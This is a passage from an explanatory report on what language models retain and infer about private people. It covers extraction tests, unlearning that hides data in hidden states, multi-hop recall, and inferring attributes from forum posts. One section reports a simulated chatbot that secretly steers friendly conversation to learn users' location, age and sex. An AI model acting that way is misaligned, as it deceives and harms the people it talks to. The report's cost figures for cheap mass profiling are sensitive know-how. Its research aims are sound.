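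These correlations also compare training methods, with each data point averaged over 100 canaries. Even a correlation of 1 would not mean that the medications a model could complete were the same ones it could give in answer to a question. An auditor who wants to know about Ines needs the two tests to agree on individual secrets, which the experiment doesn't measure.

The scores do agree when a model has learned almost nothing. Under differential privacy, both perplexities stayed high even for canaries with 64 copies, and the probability of generating a medication from its record stayed below one in 100 billion. If the protection stopped the model from learning the fact in any wording, a good result on one score probably means a good result on the other.

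Rewriting doesn't offer the same assurance. When GPT-5.5 paraphrased every copy of a record before training, with instructions to keep every medical fact, the trained model's probability of generating the medication from the original record fell to between one in a billion and one in a thousand. But the model had never trained on the original record, so the drop may partly reflect an unfamiliar prompt. After training on paraphrases, Hubble's larger model also did worse when the prompt followed the original biography, but better when the prompt contained only a name. A developer who paraphrases personal data and then runs an exact-match test could therefore mistake the effect of changed wording for protection. When GPT-5.5 was told to replace distinctive details with fictional ones, both scores improved substantially over direct fine-tuning, because the model never trained on most of the secrets.

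Suppose ten websites reprint the article about Ines Varga word for word, and ten others report a second patient's diagnosis, each in its own words. If the results with invented people also hold for real people, an exact-match test is more likely to flag the article about Ines, but a stranger who knows only a patient's name is more likely to get the second patient's diagnosis from the model.

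## Can a model hold a fact about a person and fail to state it?

If a model correctly answers a question about Ines Varga's diagnosis, and a control rules out a lucky guess, the model has retained the fact. A wrong answer could mean that training never stored the diagnosis in the weights, or that the weights hold it but the question failed to bring it out. Even a good question-and-answer test therefore gives only a lower bound on how many facts about people the model retains.

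### Encoded facts and recalled facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to tell the two explanations apart. They call a fact encoded if a model can reproduce it in the setting where it originally appeared. To test this, they give the model the opening of a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the fact. The fact counts as encoded if the model can either complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing part.

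In the recall test, the model answers without seeing the article. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, two ask for the band, and the model has to get all four right. For every question in both tests, the researchers sampled eight answers and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. They ran the recall questions once with the model answering immediately and once with "thinking", in which it generates some reasoning first.

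They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including versions of Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemma 3. The table shows how the facts divided for six of them.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
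| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

(The remaining facts, at most 1% per model, failed the encoding test but came out with thinking, perhaps by inference.)

Thinking let the models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. An auditor who switches thinking off to save money could miss facts that an ordinary user would get. The larger Gemma model encoded far more facts than the smaller one, but it also had a larger share of facts that it encoded but couldn't recall (31.6%, compared with 13.0%).

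The "not recalled" column overstates how much a questioner can't extract, because the test for recall is stricter than the test for encoding. One success out of two counts as encoding, while recall requires four out of four. Requiring four out of four suits someone who wants a reliable product, but not someone assessing privacy, since a single working question is enough to expose Ines. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the recall failures came from the reverse questions alone, so a model could name the bassist every time and still count as unable to recall the fact.

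The encoding figures may also be too high, because a hundred words of an article is a strong cue. The researchers had an AI model pick out facts that were hard to guess, but testing on articles written after the models' training would be a better control.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that kept Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. This seems to conflict with the experiments on invented biographies, in which models trained on a single wording often couldn't answer questions. But Wikipedia's facts also appear on many other pages in different wordings, which probably gave the models the variety that a single biography lacks.

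### How far this carries over to a private person

Some of the facts are about people, and at least one is medical, namely the condition that left a named child without a heartbeat for two hours. But the shares in the table also cover facts about bands, films and administrative districts, and every fact comes from a Wikipedia article.

In this data, the closest match to a fact about an obscure person is a fact from an article with few readers. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Direct recall of the encoded facts differed much more, at 63.3% for the least-viewed fifth and 84.6% for the most-viewed. If this pattern holds beyond Wikipedia, a question-and-answer test misses a larger share of what a model retains about obscure people than about famous ones.

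The high encoding rates almost certainly don't extend to facts as rare as Ines's diagnosis. Even a little-read Wikipedia article is copied across the web, while Ines appears in one sentence in a local newspaper, and models often retain little from a single mention. The table therefore doesn't imply that GPT-5 has a 95% chance of holding her diagnosis.

A model can also recognise an answer that it can't produce. Gekhman and colleagues used a classifier that scores answers from a model's internal activity, and it found right answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts. They measured knowledge as the share of right-and-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. On this measure, the classifier beat the best scores based on outputs by 40% on average, with a gap of 14% for a Llama model and 57% for a Gemma model. Because the gap varies this much, no standard correction can turn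 a question-and-answer score into an estimate of everything a model retains.

The best output-based score came from showing the model a proposed answer and measuring how strongly it predicted "True". Someone who suspects that Ines has epilepsy may therefore learn more by asking a model to confirm it than by asking what illness she has. An auditor can use the same method, but also has to propose other illnesses, such as asthma and diabetes, to check whether the model confirms any illness it is offered.

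### The same person under another name

Suppose Ines Varga marries and becomes Ines Holm. The newspaper article still calls her Ines Varga, so the model could fail to answer a question about Ines Holm even if it would answer the same question about Ines Varga.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* with Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types an alternative name to the right article. They kept each question and its answer fixed and changed only the name. For example, Pythia 12B output "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms.

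In a pilot with Pythia 12B, they compared 14,489 pairs of questions:

| | Right under the main name | Wrong under the main name |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under the other name** | 4,285 | 608 |
| **Wrong under the other name** | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Changing the name changed whether the model answered correctly in 23.7% of pairs. That figure makes the model look more consistent than it was, because it answered nearly half of the pairs wrong under both names. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly under the main name, it failed 40% under the other name.

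A model can also get a fact right under only one of a person's names by guessing. The model gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one for his nickname, Pepillo II. It may have learned his sport under the nickname, or "soccer" may have been a good guess for a Spanish nickname. The 608 pairs the model got right only under the other name probably include many such guesses.

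The main experiment used 14,672 facts, 15,888 alternative names and 13 models. Changes in accents, capitals and punctuation mattered least, so a model that can answer a question about Ines Varga can probably answer it when her name is written Inés Varga. Alternative names and abbreviations mattered most. This group includes birth names, married names, given names and pseudonyms, but the researchers don't report separate results for them. Initials were especially difficult. Longer versions of a name worked better, perhaps because they often contain the usual one, so "Ines Varga-Holm" may be a better prompt than "Ines Holm".

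The names aren't entirely separate, though. Accuracy rose with the number of times the training data mentioned someone under any name, even after the researchers controlled for how common the name in the question was. The correlations were weak, at 0.2 or less. They suggest that new articles about Ines Holm could slightly improve a model's answers about Ines Varga. But when the researchers asked Pythia 12B directly whether two names belonged to the same person or thing, its balanced accuracy was 52%, where chance is 50%.

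All the names were in English, so the experiment can't show what happens with transliterations. If a Serbian newspaper had written about Инес Варга, a model might link the facts to that spelling and not to the English one.

### From a fact back to a name

Most tests prompt a model with a person's name to get a fact about that person. A stranger might instead have a phone number or a diagnosis and want to know whose it is.

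Early chat models often failed to state a fact about a person that they could state when asked from the other direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it might identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but fail to name her son.

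Fame and guessing could affect the celebrity results, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models couldn't answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" Models could easily reverse a statement of this kind when it was in the prompt, so the failure came from what training had stored or from retrieving it, rather than from an inability to reverse the relation.

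Newer models have much less trouble recalling facts in reverse, at least facts from Wikipedia. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

Researchers disagree about why models still fail reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions and found that the reverse versions were no harder than the forward ones. They conclude that the models hold the link in both directions and only fail to recall one of them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on four reversal benchmarks and reached a different conclusion in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Their models answered reverse questions correctly only when training had made them predict the name itself, and they appeared to store the two directions as separate entries.

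The multiple-choice result doesn't settle this, because the options contain the names. A model could check each name in the forward direction. Thinking may help in the same way if the model first lists some likely names. A stranger with a list of the staff at Ines's hospital could also check each name by hand.

Another explanation for the newer models' success is that well-known facts appear in both orders in their training data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The newspaper's sentence about Ines puts her name first. A model that learned only from that sentence might give her diagnosis when asked about her by name, but fail to name her when asked who stopped driving after an epilepsy diagnosis in 2019.

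### Refusals

A model that refuses to discuss Ines's health may still have her diagnosis in its weights, but some tests treat a refusal as evidence that the fact is gone. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark for removing facts about fictional actors, counts unlearning as successful when a model responds that it doesn't have access to the information. Developers can train a model to give that response whether or not it has retained the fact.

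Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that some methods presented as unlearning leave the model's weights unchanged. They alter the user's prompt before the model processes it, or change how the system picks output tokens. This can work well enough in a chat product whose developer controls the whole system. But if the developer releases the weights, they still contain the information the method was supposed to remove.

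### What unlearning leaves behind

Other unlearning methods change the weights, usually by further training. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had never trained on the data, which is what someone asking a company to erase their data would expect.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines two scores that researchers often use to check the result. For verbatim memorization, the model continues a text from its opening, and the score measures how many words the continuation shares, in order, with the original. For knowledge memorization, the model answers a question, and the score compares its answer with the correct one in a similar way. The second score can catch a fact that the first misses, but both depend on what the model outputs.

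Hu and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned a model to memorize these details. They then used five unlearning methods to try to make the model forget some of the people. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense that contained no postcode, so the unlearning would have seemed successful under both a verbatim test and direct questioning. With full access to the model, the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. Nobody could guess that many six-character codes, so the method had hidden the postcodes rather than erased them.

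A piece of linear algebra helps to explain how the output can lose a fact that the rest of the model keeps. A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The last step multiplies the final hidden state *h* by a matrix *W* and adds a constant *b*, which gives every token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Suppose there is a direction *v* for which *Wv* has the same value, *c*, for every token. Moving the hidden state any distance *a* along *v* then has no effect on the output:

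$$\text{softmax}(W(h + av) + b) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b + ac\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The hidden state could carry Ines's diagnosis along *v*, but no prompt would reveal it through that final step. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to directions that affect the output only slightly, and proves that leakage in the output can fall to zero while the hidden state keeps as much information as before.

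The proof shows only that this can happen. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer, using some of the supposedly forgotten answers, and tested it on others. One question was in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer in the news article was 2005. After three different unlearning methods, the model's outputs were 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder produced 2005 every time from a layer near the end.

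One question can't show how often leakage occurs, but the researchers report substantial leakage across three benchmarks. A decoder trained on some of the removed answers might also pick up hints about the rest, so the best control is to train the same decoder on a model that never had the article. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) also found that a simpler linear method could still read forgotten data from internal activity. The amount left correlated with the models' vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct the data.

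Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed an unlearning method that trains the model against such decoders. When they tried to restore the removed news stories, the verbatim score was 61% lower with their method than with a rival method designed to resist restoration, but the knowledge score was only 19% lower.

### Suppression that turns out to be damage

A developer can try to find and weaken the internal features that correspond to personal data instead of retraining the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested this on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on invented medical notes. Each note ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They tested three layers per model and four kinds of data, for a total of 36 cases.

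In 17 of the 36 cases, the probability of the correct personal data dropped, which is the usual sign of success. But a large enough disturbance to a model's internal activity can lower the probability of almost any output. As a control, the researchers disturbed the activity by the same amount in random directions. Only one case passed their stricter test, which required the chosen feature to have at least five times the effect of the random disturbance and to make the correct tokens rank lower among the model's predictions.

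In some of the other cases, the random push suppressed the personal data more than the chosen feature did. Two of the failed cases also lowered the models' scores on standard exams by 12 to 34 percentage points, while the one that passed lowered them by at most one point. Much of the apparent privacy came from making the models worse in general.

### Deletion in one language

A model that seems to have forgotten a fact in English may still retain it in another language. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used invented authors whose biographies exist in five languages. They applied unlearning to Llama 3 in English to remove some of these authors, then compared the result with a model that had never trained on them. The unlearned model passed if the test showed no clear difference between the two (*p* > 0.1). It passed in English, Spanish,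 Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi script.

A model that fails this test would not necessarily reveal the facts, because a badly damaged model also differs from one that never had the data. In the same paper's English results, a crude method called gradient ascent left Llama 3 with a usefulness score of zero, and the model still failed, with a *p*-value of about 10<sup>-22</sup>. Models tended to be less useful after unlearning when tested in Hindi script, so damage may explain part of that failure. The experiment also changed the script of the whole question, not only the name. Still, a clean result for "Ines Varga" is not a good reason to assume a clean result for "Инес Варга".

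*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a benchmark that uses invented profiles, states that a low leakage score means only that the questions tried failed to recover the information, and that the model may still represent the person.

A good result also may not last, because later fine-tuning can make hidden personal data retrievable again. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such increase in retrieval in a matching model that had never been exposed to the data. If a hospital fine-tunes a model that passed every question about Ines, someone would have to ask the questions again.

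## Can a model join facts scattered over its training documents?

Someone who asks a model whether Ines Varga has epilepsy wants one fact, and one document is enough to supply it. Combining facts about her may require several documents. Without web search, and with no documents in the prompt, a model has to make the combination from its weights alone. It could do so in three ways:

- **Listing** means outputting several facts about her side by side, as in a short profile.
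- **Chaining** means using one fact to reach another. If someone asks which illness the 43-year-old woman in Tarn Valley Harriers has, a model has to get from the race results to Ines's name, and from her name to the diagnosis in the newspaper.
- **Induction** means working out a fact that no document states, from hints spread over many documents.

Researchers call chaining and induction of this kind out-of-context reasoning, because the facts come from training and don't appear in the prompt (the "context").

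### Several facts under one name

Listing is easiest for a model. The prompt gives Ines's name, and each fact is linked to that name, so a model that can answer three separate questions about her can probably write the three answers in a row. If it can't, the user can ask the questions one at a time and combine the answers.

A model is still less likely to produce a complete profile than any single fact in it. Suppose it gets each of the three facts right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all three right about 22% of the time, but at least two right about 65% of the time, and two may be enough to harm her.

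An experiment with famous facts suggests that a strong model can recall two facts at once fairly easily. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models to add two remembered numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the atomic number of an element, and to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of the sums right, but only 36% of its answers were right when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. That extra step is a small case of chaining, because the model has to use one result to look up another.

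### Where was Russ's spouse born?

Early experiments found that models had great difficulty joining facts from separate documents. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, then tested whether the models could behave as described. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, so the model was supposed to reply in German when a prompt named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English.

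After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 gave the right kind of reply at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, it did so 17% of the time. To test whether models could combine facts from separate documents, the researchers added documents stating that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and wrote prompts that referred to Pangolin only as Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%. This score probably understates how well the models had connected the facts, because a model could connect them and still fail at the chatbot's task.

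Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided that problem by asking for plain facts. They invented 693 couples and gave each two facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, requires using both facts in turn. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact, with the two facts in separate documents. For 450 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn how such questions work. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

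The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning first, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Llama 3 8B did succeed without written reasoning when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets the model link Russ directly to Showing, without going through Hay. The model also answered about 20% of questions correctly when only one of the facts was new. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and relied on its existing knowledge of who created Scala. When asked directly, the model could supply only about 65% of such existing facts, which partly explains the low score.

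The success with written reasoning matters more for privacy than the failure without it, because many current chat models reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write "Ines Varga" after the first step, then recall her diagnosis as it would for any question that names her. The user doesn't have to type her name, so a filter that blocks questions containing it would let this one through.

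### Chaining famous facts

Newer models can chain some facts without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt asked models, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%.

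The two newer models did considerably better when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information, but they give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score was 46%. Greenblatt couldn't turn off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

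In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found similar success rates with facts from Wikidata, a public database. They tested each model only on questions whose steps it had already answered correctly individually. With reasoning turned off, three large open models chained two facts correctly 37% to 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-fact question correctly. The models could therefore combine two facts when they didn't have to retrieve them from their weights.

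Models can score well on questions about famous facts partly by using shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could give the correct answer, the United States, simply because that country often appears near her name. They therefore leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose subject and answer are directly linked in Wikidata, but the same names could still appear together elsewhere on the web.

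Even allowing for some shortcuts, models can now chain facts from memory. But these results concern prizewinners, film directors and chemical elements, which appear in a great many documents, so they don't overturn what Balesni and colleagues found for two newly learned facts about an obscure person.

### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Experiments on small models offer a possible reason for the difference. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts and some two-hop questions. The model could answer a new two-hop question if the second fact had already served as the second step of a training question, but it failed if it had learned that fact only on its own.

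In both cases, the model's lower layers worked out the linking name (the equivalent of "Hay"), and the upper layers then had to use that name to look up the second fact. When a fact appears in training only on its own, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers pass on the answer, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

The researchers fixed this by running the text through the same layers twice, which let the model use its lower layers for both lookups. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that a looped model still answered almost none of the questions whose linking name was missing from the two-hop training examples. This is probably a stricter test, and closer to Ines's situation. Many sentences on the web connect facts through a celebrity, but three passing mentions of a nurse are unlikely to include one that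 connects facts through her. Zhang and Chen also designed a model that answered these questions almost perfectly when they trained it to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers do with language models, its accuracy rose and then declined.

How a document conveys a fact can also affect chaining. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models 20 pairs of invented facts about a country's capital and the animal that the capital is famous for. One set of documents stated the facts plainly, while the other only implied them. For example, a document could imply that Paris is the capital of France by stating that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green.

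Three models trained on the plain statements answered every direct question correctly, but only 35% to 39% of the two-hop questions. With the indirect documents, they answered 95% to 100% of the direct questions and 81% to 93% of the two-hop questions. No passage in the indirect documents names the capital outright, so an exact-match test on them could only check whether a model reproduces the text about colours. It would miss the facts that the models were best at using. People reveal things indirectly, as Ines did when she mentioned her night shifts in a post about tomatoes, but few write in riddles, so the effect may be weaker with ordinary text.

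It's not clear why even the plain statements worked better here than in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, where chaining two new facts failed completely. The two experiments differed in many ways, including the number of facts.

Small models may also fail because they are bad at combining facts from any source. A later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series gave models a prompt containing three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. No model with up to 8 billion weights reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, although the largest standard models reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested easily combined two facts in a prompt, so a small model's failure is weak evidence about what a larger one could do.

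### A city found from its distances

Chaining requires documents that state each step, whereas in induction no document states the answer or any step towards it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of distance, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance fits every point on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows the location to at most two points, and a distance from a third usually settles it. The documents therefore identify City 50337 as Paris only when combined.

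The researchers used five hidden cities, with 5,045 training examples for each. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the models couldn't infer the answer from a nearby city. When asked which city a number stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities but not which number stood for each would be right about 20% of the time.

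GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and had to answer without written reasoning. It therefore seems unlikely that the fine-tuned models recalled individual distances and worked out the city only when asked. Training apparently stored the city's identity in the weights, although no training document contained it.

Another of their tasks required the models to combine very weak evidence. Some models trained on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

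Later experiments have found induction in other settings, mostly involving how a model or chatbot behaves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act in general as if it came from the 19th century. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then put examples of a chatbot's replies in the prompt and asked for its name. GPT-4o could identify the chatbot that replied in German, but not the one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers or the one that used words beginning with vowels. This is a little like recognising the author of an unsigned post, although a chatbot that answers everything in German is much easier to recognise than most authors.

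Treutlein and colleagues warn that induction was unreliable even with data they designed for the purpose, and that ordinary training data contains many irrelevant documents. Ordinary data also rarely contains 5,000 consistent hints about a single fact concerning a private person.

### The dancer who hated country music

In the experiment closest to personal data, Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs into the web text they used to train the Hubble models. The people in each chat had played assigned characters, and the researchers gave one speaker a random username. One such speaker, FloodBassoon371, called dancing "my ticket to fame" and hated dancing to country music. The character's description was not in the training data. It included being an amazing dancer and cringing at country music.

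The researchers tested whether the models could connect usernames with descriptions. When a model had to pick the right description for a username from ten options, it did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The best result for picking the right username for a description was 34%, which the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens achieved for chats with 64 copies.

Both tests use the same quantity, the probability of the description after the username:

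$$P(\text{description} \mid \text{username})$$

In the first test, the username stays fixed and the descriptions vary. Some descriptions are more predictable than others, whoever they are about, and this can hide a weak link to the username. In the second test, only the username varies, so that predictability can't affect the choice. This may be why only the second test found a link. Verbatim memory may also have hurt the models' results in the first test, because the better they memorized the chats, the lower the probability they gave to the descriptions.

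The result is evidence of inference more than aggregation. Each description matches a single chat that appeared repeatedly in the training data, so a model didn't have to join facts from separate documents. But the result shows that a model can link an account name to a description that wasn't in its training data. Someone who knows that a dancer hates country music could use that link to make a better guess at which of ten usernames is hers.

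### Three documents about Ines Varga

The table applies these findings to the newspaper article, the gardening post and the race results.

| Question | What the model has to do | How likely it is to work |
|---|---|---|
| What is there to know about Ines Varga? | List her epilepsy, night shifts, age and club | Likely, if it can answer a question about each |
| How old was she when doctors told her that she had epilepsy? | Recall her age in the race, the year of the race and the year of the diagnosis, then subtract | Possible, if it retained all three. Gemini 3 Pro did well on similar sums with famous facts |
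| Which illness does the 43-year-old woman in Tarn Valley Harriers have? | Chain from the club to her name, then to the diagnosis | Unlikely without written reasoning. With it, the model must still get from a description to a name, which is often the harder direction |
| Could her working hours affect her health? | Combine her epilepsy and night shifts with the general knowledge that lack of sleep can bring on seizures | Easier with written reasoning, but none of these experiments tested it |
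| What is her job? | Induce it from hints | Very unlikely, because the documents contain only one hint, the night shifts |

Suppose the race took place in 2024 and a model correctly answers the second question with "about 38", although no training document contains that answer. Exact-match tests, near-verbatim tests and extraction probabilities all need a training passage to compare with, so none of them can detect this answer.

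These tests could check each of the three documents separately, but they would not show whether the model can combine them. A model might complete all three and still be unable to connect them. Similarly, the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could state both facts about a couple but couldn't combine them without writing out their reasoning.

### The lack of evidence on real people

There is very little evidence on how well models can join facts about real private people. Greenblatt and Detkov and colleagues used well-known facts, and most of the other experiments used invented ones. Studies of real personal data tend to look at one detail at a time. Subramani and colleagues checked each email address, phone number and IP address against the document it came from. *Leak It* (2026), an audit of the Pythia and OLMo models, found its test cases by searching the training data for patterns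 such as email addresses, and deliberately did not search for any particular person. That was considerate, because gathering everything a model retains about a private person would invade their privacy, but it means the audit can't show whether a model will produce two details about the same person together.

The AgentDoxx experiment did involve real people, but its prompts contained interviews full of clues, so the models didn't have to assemble anyone's details from their weights alone. None of these experiments gave a model only the name of a private person mentioned in a few unconnected documents and measured how much of the documents' combined information about that person it could produce.

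## What can a model work out about a person it has retained nothing about?

A model can reveal something about a person even if no training document mentions them. In attribute inference, the prompt supplies everything specific to the person, and the weights supply only general knowledge. By contrast, a model can combine facts from its weights only if it has retained them.

### A tram, a bread roll and a late handover

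Suppose someone writes this on an anonymous forum:

> Handover overran again so I missed the last Supertram. Twelve hours of obs and call bells, then a cold breadcake for tea.

A model can infer the author's city and job, though the post names neither. The Supertram runs in and around Sheffield, in northern England, and "breadcake" means a bread roll in parts of Yorkshire. "Obs" is hospital slang for observations, such as regular checks of a patient's pulse and blood pressure, and call bells suggest a ward. The author is probably a nurse in Sheffield, though a healthcare assistant could have written the same post.

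Clues like these add up quickly. Suppose that 1% of the forum's users live in Sheffield, and that they are 200 times as likely as other users to mention the Supertram and 10 times as likely to write "breadcake". If the two clues are otherwise independent, the odds that the author lives in Sheffield are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 200 \times 10 \approx 20$$

to 1, or a probability of about 95%. A model may not calculate anything like this, but its training has taught it which words go with which places and jobs. None of that training text has to be about the author.

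### Eight attributes in Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. In one of its examples, GPT-4 places a commenter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in that city.

Researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of them read the profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each author, then kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. Nine models guessed the attributes from the comments, without the names of the forums they came from. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its top three guesses 95.2% of the time.

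| Attribute | First guess correct (GPT-4) | What the model had to give |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | One of two options |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | Free text |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | One of four options |
| Current location | 86.2% | Free text |
| Age | 78.3% | An age within five years |
| Occupation | 71.6% | Free text |
| Education | 67.8% | One of six options |
| Income | 62.5% | One of five bands |

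These figures, including GPT-4's 62.5% accuracy on income, apply to a selected set of Reddit profiles, not to Reddit users in general. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they scored only attributes that a human reader had already found, which left 40 income labels from 520 profiles. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the human reader's label, which could be wrong. When they labelled about a quarter of the data a second time, 222 of 246 labels agreed.

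Some of the successes required little inference. The researchers rated the difficulty of each label from 1 to 5, and about a quarter were at level 1, where the commenter more or less states the answer. To measure accuracy without such statements, they ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that removes places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. Across the five attributes they tested this way, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% at level 1, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% at level 3. The drop at level 5 was even smaller, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but that level has only 13 labels, so the difference is a single answer.

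The labelling took 112 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed all the profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or 4 cents a profile. Staab and colleagues describe this as 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares the total hours of human work with the running time of eight parallel GPT-4 processes, so one process would have been about 30 times as fast as one person. The price matters more than the speed, because at 4 cents a profile someone could afford to profile thousands of people who would never have been worth an investigator's time.

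They also simulated a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time overall and 67.9% of the time for sex, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

### Did the models recognise the authors?

Reddit comments from 2012 to 2016 may well have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 could therefore have remembered where an author lived instead of working it out.

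Staab and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the comments, using the 720 that had at least 100 tokens. They gave models the first part of each comment and compared the output with the next 50 tokens. They checked every continuation more than 60% similar to the original and found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. They concluded that the models had not memorized the comments.

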